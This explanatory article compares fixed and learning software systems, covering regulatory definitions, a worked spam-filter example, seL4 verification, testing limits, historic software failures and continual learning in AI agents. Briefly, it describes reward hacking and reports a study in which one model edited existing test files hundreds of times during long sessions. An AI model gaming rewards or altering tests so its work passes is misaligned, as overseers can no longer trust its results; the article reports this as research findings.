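# Fixed Software and Learning Systems: How Their Safety and Governance Differ

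## What separates a fixed system from one that learns?

A fixed system, such as a pocket calculator, is a computing system whose rules and stored values do not change through use. Under the same conditions, it handles the same input the same way on its first day and its thousandth. A learning system is one whose later behaviour depends on what it encounters after release, through a learning process that its makers either built into it or run externally. An example is an email filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as spam. Some learning systems, called self-modifying, can also change their own code or the procedure by which they learn.

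The difference matters for safety because developers test a system before people use it. The test results still apply if the system stays the same, but if it changes, somebody has to work out how much of them still holds. Regulators, courts and companies all face some version of this problem. The most widely used AI models make it harder to state because they share features of both kinds of system, since their makers built them by machine learning and then stopped the learning before release.

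### Training, weights and release

A programmer writes out the instructions for ordinary software, but in machine learning the programmer writes a general formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training then uses examples to find good values for them. Today's chatbots use neural networks, in which each weight sets the strength of a connection between two processing nodes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust those strengths when the model makes mistakes.

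OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model learning to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, its predictions are close to random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts the model's numerical weights, making words like "right" and "around" more probable. According to OpenAI, the finished model contains the adjusted weights and the code that uses them, but no copy of the sentences.

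Some training has no correct answer to compare the model's output with. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings for a chat reply, or from an automatic check of the result for a maths problem. Because the score only approximates what the designers want, a model can learn to raise it in ways they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

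Release is when the maker lets other people use the result. They usually use the model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that the maker can test, release or later restore. A frozen model is one whose weights stay constant after release.

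All this fits in two lines of notation. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $w$ for the weights (or, in hand-written software, whatever values the programmer put in). A fixed system is

$$y = f(x; w), \quad w \text{ constant.}$$

A learning system is the same function plus an update rule,

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the experience at step $t$: a user's correction, the result of an action, a reward.

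Chatbots answer partly at random. As OpenAI notes, the same question may get different answers on different occasions, and this happens even when the weights don't change. A frozen chatbot draws each answer from a fixed set of probabilities, just as a die has the same odds on every throw. So a single changed answer is not evidence of learning. To detect learning from outside, someone would have to ask the same question many times at two different times and compare how often each answer appears.

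### One spam filter, built three ways

Suppose an email program needs to catch spam, and much of the spam contains the word "prize".

The simplest spam filter is a hand-written rule that puts any message containing "prize" in the junk folder. The rule does the same thing for every user until a programmer edits it.

A trained filter replaces the rule with arithmetic. It has a weight $v$ for the word "prize" and a constant $b$, called the bias, which counts toward every message. It adds up whatever applies and converts the total into a probability of spam with the logistic function:

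$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + v)}} \quad \text{if the message contains "prize"},$$

and the same with $b$ alone if it doesn't. This is logistic regression. Before release, engineers run the filter over a large pile of emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and training settles the two numbers. Say it ends with $b = -2$ and $v = 3$. A message with "prize" then gets a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73, and a message without it gets 0.12. If the engineers freeze the filter there, those figures hold for every user on every day. When spammers start writing "pr1ze", the frozen filter goes on giving them 0.12.

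Now let the filter update on each user report. To keep the sums easy, start it with no training at all, so that $b = v = 0$ and every message gets $p = 0.50$. A user reports a message containing "prize" as spam. The update rule adds to each weight that took part

$$\text{step size} \times (1 - p) = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25.$$

Both numbers go from 0 to 0.25, the total for that message becomes 0.5, and its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. For a report that a message was legitimate, the rule subtracts the step size times $p$ instead.

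The user reported only one message, but the report also raised the bias, so a message without "prize" in it now scores 0.56. If the filter junks everything above 0.50, all later mail will go to the junk folder.

The order of the reports also matters. If the user next marks an identical message as legitimate, the probability drops to 0.47, so the two opposite reports don't cancel. If the same reports had come in the reverse order, the probability would have ended at 0.53, on the other side of the cutoff. Two people can therefore install the same filter, make the same two reports in different orders, and end up with filters that treat the same message differently. Testing the filter before anyone used it could not have revealed this difference, because every message got 0.50 at that point.

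Real filters have long worked this way. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, described one that uses this formula, with a weight for every word, all weights starting at 0, and an update after every message. They used a much smaller step of 0.02, so a first report moves each word's weight by only 0.01. By the same arithmetic, a message with 100 different words would still go from 0.50 to 0.73, because the changes add up. The filter did well for an algorithm of about ten lines. On the standard collection of emails they had used to tune the step size, with the cutoff set so that 0.1% of legitimate mail went to junk, it missed 1.72% of the spam, against 1.78% for the best competition entry. On another collection, which they had never seen, it missed 6.6%, against 3.56% for the best rival.

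### Where the official definitions draw the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold, distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and it "does not change with use". The paper's examples range from static look-up tables to complex classifiers, so a locked algorithm may well be a product of machine learning. An adaptive algorithm "changes its behavior using a defined learning process", so the same input may give one output before a change and another after it. The AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2019 were typically locked.

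The FDA placed fixed and learning systems at opposite ends of a spectrum and split adaptation into two stages. An algorithm "learns" when, for instance, new cases are added to its training database. The "update" happens when the new version goes into use. In the spam filter above, both stages happen at once, but the filter could instead collect reports all day, work out new weights overnight, and start using them only after they pass a check. A major question for approval rules for changing products is whether any person or process must check what the system has learned before the update.

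The FDA's wording fits a chatbot badly. A frozen language model does not change with use, but it fails the requirement to give the same result each time because its answers involve randomness. The FDA's later glossary of digital health terms, an educational resource with no legal force, keeps that requirement. It also gives the reason for it, which is the useful part for a chatbot: the parameters or configuration of a locked model "cannot be updated".

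Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines which systems count as AI and includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Recital 12* of the Act describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025), the European Commission interprets "may" as making adaptiveness optional, so a system can count as AI without being able to learn after release. The definition does require that the system infer from its input how to produce outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote to carry out operations automatically.

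The FDA and the EU draw the line in different places. The FDA's terms separate the frozen filter from the updating one. The EU definition separates the hand-written filter from the frozen one, and the Commission uses a trained spam detector as an example of an AI system. The EU's line is unclear in some cases. The Commission's guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people encoded all their knowledge by hand, because those systems reason from it to new conclusions. The guidelines also exclude some systems that approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", and very simple statistical predictors. A spam filter with two weights might or might not count as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the definition.

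### Four questions inside the word "learns"

People who ask whether an AI system learns may mean any of four things: whether it was built by learning, whether it keeps a lasting memory of what happens in use, whether its weights change in use, or whether it can change how it learns. We can infer very little about the other three from the answer to one.

| System | Built by learning? | Lasting memory? | Weights change in use? | Can change how it learns? |
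|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spam rule | No | No | No | No |
| Hand-written rule plus a user's block list | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen trained filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filter that updates on reports | Yes, partly or wholly after release | Only in its weights | Yes | No |
| Chatbot on a frozen model, memory off | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent on a frozen model, with memory files | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |

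The "possibly" in the last row needs explaining, since it would be natural to assume that changing how a system learns means changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools), has a notation that shows why it doesn't:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $s$ is everything the agent retains outside them, including notes, saved skills and records of past cases. With a frozen model, $\theta$ never changes and all the learning goes into $s$. But $s$ can also hold the agent's procedures for learning, such as how to choose which experiences to write down and how to check a lesson before trusting it. If the agent rewrites those procedures, the next update follows a different rule, which is why $U$ has a subscript. In this limited way, a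 model with frozen weights can help change how it learns, and this is one route to self-modification.

The difference between fixed and learning systems is also a matter of degree. The same paper sorts agents into tiers. In the lowest tier, rules set in advance determine what the agent learns from and when. In the next tier, the agent makes those choices itself while it works. The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest tier but says they show signs of the next.

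### Within a session, in a store, in the parameters

The questions about memory and weights both concern where a system stores what it learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning, meaning learning after release, into three levels on this basis.

In-context learning lasts for one session. If a user asks a chatbot to answer in French, its later replies in that session are in French, but the request does not carry over to a new session. Storage-based learning writes to an external store that the system can consult in later sessions, as chatbot memory features do. Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters in response to experience. This category includes changes to a model's weights and to an agent's architecture.

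For general-purpose models, the first two are widely used, while changing weights after release is still mostly a research subject. Narrow systems differ, as the 2006 spam filter shows. The methods for changing weights after release have their own advantages and drawbacks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues combine all three levels in one formula. The system has an internal state $z$, which may include past inputs, memories and weights, and it draws its output from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. They call a system "frozen" only if $z$ never changes from its starting value. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of a frozen model. A chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation isn't a frozen system by their definition, even though it runs on a frozen model.

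They also exclude a user's one-off decision to train a model further and the maker's release of a new version, though many people would call both learning. Neither, they argue, is continuous and autonomous in the way continual learning is. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, while business customers' data is excluded from training by default. Under the strict definition, each released version of ChatGPT is fixed, and the maker's retraining does not count as continual learning. It is also accurate to say that someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has used a product that changed in response to its users. A test of one version therefore supports claims about that version but not about the product as a whole, which includes the retraining.

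Another doubt is whether storage counts as learning at all. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can change its store, retrieve a record or score better on one task without any lasting change in its later behaviour. On this view, learning has to survive delay and interference, stay open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to cases beyond the ones remembered. The block list in the table probably does not qualify, since it stops only the addresses on it.

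Agents can adapt better than a block list does, even when the underlying model stays fixed. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes several such designs, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps an external memory that it updates and consults as it works through a sequence of tasks. It is less clear how well this works in practice. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of models and agent software, all with frozen weights, on 120 professional tasks of five levels each, where later levels build on earlier ones. The best combination cleared 47.67% of the levels. Giving agents feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the second try alone.

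These definitions set too high a bar for safety purposes because they count only improvement as learning. A memory that makes an agent worse, or just different, would not qualify, but it would still make the agent differ from the version its makers tested.

### Why a frozen model with memory is not self-contained

A system is self-contained if no outside channel alters its later behaviour. The hand-written spam rule and the frozen filter are self-contained, but the updating filter is not, because user reports alter it. A frozen language model is also self-contained if it is considered alone and carries nothing over from earlier sessions.

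Add a memory and the formula becomes

$$y_t = f(x_t, m_t; w), \qquad m_{t+1} = M(m_t, e_t).$$

The weights $w$ are still constant, but the contents of the memory, $m$, change with experience and feed into every later answer. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the company's model, Claude, can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's invoice because the supplier writes decimals with commas, and it saves a note about this. A month later it reads the note and gets the next invoice right. If the note had been wrong, the agent would have misread that invoice too, with the same weights. Memory also exists outside specialist software. Glennon reports in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, a guide for Syracuse University, that Anthropic gave persistent memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026. After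 each chat the system extracts details such as the user's role and preferences and keeps them in a running summary. Two users can therefore ask the same frozen model the same question and get different answers because their stored memories differ, not just because of chance.

An agent's behavior can also change through its tools, even with the memory feature switched off. An agent that edits a calendar or a code repository may read its changes back next week, so the calendar or repository serves as a memory even if nobody designed it as one. Tools that only read are a milder case. An agent that looks things up on the web may answer differently tomorrow because the web has changed, so it isn't self-contained even though it has learned nothing.

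Any learning system can be described mathematically as a fixed function of its whole history. We can treat $m$ as just more input to an unchanging $f$, and the updating spam filter's weights as one more input to code that never changes, so this description doesn't separate fixed systems from learning ones. The practical difference is whether a tester could have foreseen, before release, the values that the changing part would take. Testers can collect a fair sample of ordinary emails. It is much harder to sample what an agent's memory will hold after six months of use, particularly since, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, the system's own outputs help determine what it encounters next.

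Makers can close some of these channels. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Temporary Chat neither uses nor creates memories. Earlier turns in a temporary chat still affect later ones.

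## How safe can fixed software be?

Several kinds of safety work are easier when a system cannot change after release, because people use exactly what the testers examined. If the frozen spam filter junks an important email, an engineer can run the same email through the same weights, get the same result, and trace which weight caused it. Tests by different people in different years all examine the same system, so their results can be combined. Anyone can check which version they have by computing a hash of the file, a short string that in practice changes if even one character of the file does. When one customer reports a fault, the maker can use the hash to find every other customer with the same file. A mathematical proof about the program also continues to apply.

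Fixed software can still be unsafe. A fault remains in every copy until somebody removes it, and some faults have no effect until the conditions that trigger them occur, which can take years. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well people can find faults before release, and on whether the system is later used in the conditions they planned for.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must do. Testing can't establish this for most programs because they have too many possible inputs to try. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs. A proof can cover all of them, just as algebra can show that an equation holds for every $x$.

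The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart, and a microkernel is one cut down to the minimum. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the central proof, functional correctness, which shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. On some processors, another proof connects the C code to the machine code that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. Other proofs, about the specification itself, show that the kernel stops an application from changing another's data, interfering with its resources or reading its secrets without permission.

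According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since researchers completed that proof in 2009. People have found defects in versions of seL4 that the proofs don't cover. They have also found defects in every kind of unverified code within the covered versions.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where faults are still possible. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm chips) are correct, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. They don't cover about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The secrecy proof also excludes timing channels, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Heiser notes in *seL4* (2026) that the verification so far applies only to a kernel running on a single processor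 core.

One of these assumptions failed in 2026. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical fault on some 32-bit Arm chips. The kernel could try to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, which would crash the whole system. The fault was in all previous versions, including verified ones. The theorems were still true, but their proofs assume that cache maintenance works, so they did not cover the code that caused the crash.

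A proof also can't show that the specification describes the right behavior. Heiser points out that people's expectations of a system are informal, so there is nothing exact to compare the specification with. Researchers can get closer to showing this by proving that the specification has particular properties, as they did for secrecy, but somebody still has to think of those properties.

The main obstacle to proving more software correct has been the amount of work required. Heiser says that the original seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

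Changing a verified program means more proof work. One version of seL4 lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely, which cars need, but it required such wide-ranging changes to the kernel that the old proof did not cover it. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, finished the new functional correctness proof for one family of processors (RISC-V) in June 2026 and is still adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

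A system can sometimes change how it runs and keep its proof, if the changes stay within limits the proof covers. The seL4 secrecy proof used to require a timetable, built into the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same slices of time for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft has since verified a version that can load different timetables while running, such as one for starting up and another for normal operation. Switching timetables is still very different from learning, because the proof has to cover in advance every timetable the kernel will accept.

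AI is now lowering the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These properties are much narrower than functional correctness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 points where testers normally feed in random data, for inputs under 64 MB and in a modelled computing environment.

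*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a single program, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the program's unmodified machine code, including proofs that messages have the secrecy the protocol is designed to provide. A small checking program verified every line. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify what the code should do and how the processor behaves. If proofs become this easy to produce, makers may be able to prove each new version afresh, and changing a verified program would no longer take years.

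### What a clean test record supports

Most software has no proof behind it, so its makers rely on testing. Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, and testers try $n$ independent cases. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If the testers do see $n$ passes in a row, they can rule out any $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest failure rate they can't rule out satisfies

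$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. A service that handles a million requests a day could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail about 1,000 times a day.

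The bound also depends on how the testers chose the cases. A deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input, so running one email through the frozen spam filter 3,000 times counts as only one trial. The testers need a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. If the inputs later change, or an attacker starts picking them, the bound no longer applies.

The bound also holds for only one version of the software. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the engineers will want to fix the fault. But the repaired program is a new version, and strictly speaking its count of trials starts again at zero. Engineers usually argue that most of the old evidence carries over because the fix was small. That is often reasonable, but it is a judgement about the code rather than a statistical result. A system that changes every day would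 need such a judgement, or new tests, every day.

No practical amount of testing can show that the most critical software is safe enough, even if the software never changes. Flight-critical parts of commercial aircraft are commonly required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need over 340 years to complete them.

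Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways around this and rejected both. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that such models still need far too much testing.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and run them together. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion runs. Testers could check each version with 300,000 failure-free runs, which is feasible. But the failures may not be independent, because separate teams may find the same part of a problem hard and make mistakes on the same inputs. To show that joint failures are that rare, testers would have to watch for joint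 failures, which takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

Littlewood similarly concluded, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. For example, if someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees $n$ clean runs, they should put the chance that the next $n$ are also clean at $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. To be confident of a million clean runs, they need either many more than a million tests or some other reason to trust the program, such as a proof or a very simple design.

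### How fixed software has failed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Nobody officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so the standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically blocked the beam when the machine's settings didn't match. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

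In two of the accidents, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the wrong kind of beam and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. This left part of the machine set up for one kind of beam and part for the other. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but its interlocks prevented overdoses.

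The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before its first accident. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an accident support an upper bound no lower than 0.6% on the risk per patient. Conditions had also changed, because the operator had learned to type faster with practice. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced it by practising the same keystrokes until they could enter them fast enough. They could do this because the software had not changed since the accident. A system that had kept learning might no longer have had the fault.

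Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like this one are unusual in computer-related accidents. More often, the people who wrote the requirements left something out or did not foresee some condition. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, was closer to this pattern. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the official inquiry, the flight was normal for 36 seconds. Then both inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and motion, failed. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

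The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that large, and the engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the unit running the software shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

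Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on that rocket, but little evidence of how it would behave on one with a different trajectory. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's system for sending orders to the stock market went wrong while handling 212 small customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a trading function Knight had stopped using years earlier but had never deleted. On the server the technician had missed, the switch turned that function back on.

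The old function had once stopped sending orders when a customer's request was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and never retested the function. The server now sent orders without stopping. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running the old function too. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards had been inadequate, and Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges.

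None of the code involved changed itself, and comparing hashes across the eight servers would have revealed the mismatch before trading began. But unchanging code helps only if someone checks that the right version is installed, and Knight had no procedure requiring that check.

### Frozen models

A frozen AI model shares some of these advantages. Its maker can identify a version, repeat a test and restore an old checkpoint. Proof is much harder, because nobody has a specification to prove the model against. The seL4 specification lists what the kernel must do in each situation, and engineers can read the code that does it. A language model has billions of weights instead of readable code, and "gives no harmful advice" has no exact definition. Researchers can prove limited properties of some neural networks, for instance that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter the label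 the network gives it, but such a proof doesn't establish that the label is right. For most of what people want from a model, the evidence comes from tests, which have the limits described by the 3/n bound.

Frozen models also lose accuracy as the world changes and becomes less like their training data, a problem called distribution shift. The spam filter that keeps passing "pr1ze" is a small example. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured the effect on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They trained four standard types of model, ranging from linear regression to a neural network, on past data and then tested them on data from later and later dates without retraining. Performance got worse with age in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly,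 so a model that did well last month might no longer be reliable.

The 91% figure comes from small models that predicted numbers, and it shouldn't be applied to chatbots. A frozen chatbot has a related problem, since its weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. Web search can fill in some of what is missing, but this makes the whole system less self-contained. Agents with fixed weights can also act harmfully. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented this in August 2026.

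### The risk of not updating

Testing a system thoroughly and then never changing it works well for a calculator but badly for anything connected to the internet, because attackers keep learning after the software is released. A flaw unknown at release becomes dangerous once somebody finds it, and AI has made finding flaws much faster. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May to discuss weaknesses that a new AI model had found in the company's code, which Microsoft was rushing to fix. A customer who refuses the resulting updates keeps a program that has a long test record but also has flaws that attackers may now know about.

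Even seL4 needs updates. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of the problems. The Foundation recommends that users upgrade.

Leaving a frozen model in use carries risks even if nobody attacks it. A medical model, for example, may become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts seeing different patients. Its users then have to choose between a known version that is getting worse and a new one with a shorter record, and regulators who approved the old version have to decide whether their approval covers the new one.

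Makers can update software and still keep much of the benefit of constancy if they freeze each new version, test it before release, and save the old one in case they need to roll back. They need to test the rollback too, since restoring old code spread Knight's fault from one server to eight.

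## How can a system learn after release?

A released AI system can learn within a conversation, from notes it keeps between conversations, from further training by its maker, or by changing its own weights in response to experience. The table orders these methods by how deeply they change the system.

| Method | What it stores | Who can read it | How to undo it | In commercial use in late 2026? |
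|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a conversation | The text of the session | The user, mostly | Start a new session | Yes, in every chatbot |
| Written memories and skill files | Notes, instructions and scripts | Anyone with access to the files | Edit or delete them | Yes, widely |
| Retraining by the maker | New weights | Nobody directly; people can only test what the weights do | Restore the old checkpoint | Yes, by all major AI companies |
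| Weight changes from the system's own experience | New weights, perhaps different for each user | Nobody directly | Restore a checkpoint, if somebody saved one | In narrow systems such as spam filters; mostly research for language models |

### Learning within a conversation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it processes everything in its context window, which holds the conversation so far. If a user pastes in three invoices with the right category beside each, the model will usually categorise a fourth in the same way, because the examples are part of its input and make a matching answer more probable. Researchers demonstrated this in-context learning on a broad range of tasks in 2020.

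Context windows have grown, and some now hold over a million tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from the first half of 2026, compares a window of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book. When a session outgrows its window, the software around the model usually replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

Most tests of AI agents start each task in a fresh session, but people often leave one session open for days. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 40 tasks in a row, either operating a simulated smartphone or fixing software problems, and compared the results with separate runs of the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their separate-run scores on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three did less work per task, writing up to 60% fewer tokens, partly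 because they reused what they had already found out.

The models became less reliable in a way that the averages don't show. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of tasks that a model solved on every repeated attempt fell. DeepSeek v4 Pro also edited existing test files, which check whether the code works, 542 times in the long sessions, compared with 56 times in separate ones.

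All three models did worse on the software tasks when Froger and colleagues raised the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, letting them keep far more of the raw history. Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 points below its score on separate tasks, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points. A window of only 32,000 tokens caused trouble on the smartphone tasks, because frequent compaction threw away details the models needed.

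### Written memories and skill files

Besides chatbot memory features, written memories include the instruction files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of each session. They also include skill files, which hold instructions and scripts that an agent opens when they are relevant to a task. Larger memory stores need a search step to find relevant passages and insert them into the context window. In every case the text ends up in the context window, so this is still in-context learning, but with material from earlier sessions.

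These memories may have different lifetimes. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes automatic memories that expire after 90 days and recommends that people review the AGENTS.md file every quarter.

Because the memory is text, a person can find and correct a mistake in it, but only if someone looks. In one of Froger and colleagues' smartphone sessions, an agent wrote a script to fetch the user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks, although it would miss contacts in any longer list. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may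 explain part of the gap.

Deleting a bad note also doesn't undo what the agent did while relying on it. If the agent used the incomplete contact list to send invitations, somebody still has to find the people it left out.

Adding more memory software does not reliably help either. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, compared ten set-ups across ten models. Every kind of memory scored better than none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent with built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

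### Retraining by the maker

A maker can also train a model further, sometimes on users' conversations, and release the result as a new version. New versions usually come weeks or months apart. The code editor Cursor has cut this to hours for some of its models by training them on how people respond to live suggestions.

The gap gives the maker time to filter the data and test the new checkpoint. Restoring the old checkpoint later undoes the whole update, including any improvements. Removing a single item from what the model learned in training is much harder. Someone can delete a customer's address from a memory file, but if the address was in the training data, training has mixed its effect into many weights along with the effects of other data, and the only sure remedy is to train again without it.

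### Why new learning can overwrite old

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on something new can make it worse at tasks it already does well. Research in 1989 showed this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in a network that learned tasks one after another.

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the problem. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. Suppose the loss is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w+1)^2$ on task B. Training on A moves $w$ to 1, where A's loss is 0. If engineers then train the model on B alone, $w$ moves to $-1$, where B's loss is 0 but A's is 4. The second round of training contained no examples of A, so A's loss had no effect on how $w$ changed.

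One remedy is to add a penalty of $(w-1)^2$ for moving away from A's solution. Training on B then minimises

$$(w+1)^2 + (w-1)^2 = 2w^2 + 2,$$

so $w$ settles at 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. Multiplying the penalty by a strength $\lambda$ moves the result to $w = (\lambda-1)/(\lambda+1)$. At $\lambda = 9$, for example, $w$ is 0.8. A's loss is then only 0.04, but B's is 3.24, so the model has kept the old task by barely learning the new one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

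Another remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. In this model, training on equal amounts of A and B gives exactly the sum above, and $w$ again settles at 0. Replay suits a maker that still has its old training data. It is harder for a system that learns from a stream of live experience and keeps no record of it.

Real networks have billions of weights, and many of them matter little to any particular task. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes advantage of this by penalising changes to some weights more than others:

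$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \,(w_i - w^*_{A,i})^2.$$

Here $w^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's answers on A are to that weight.

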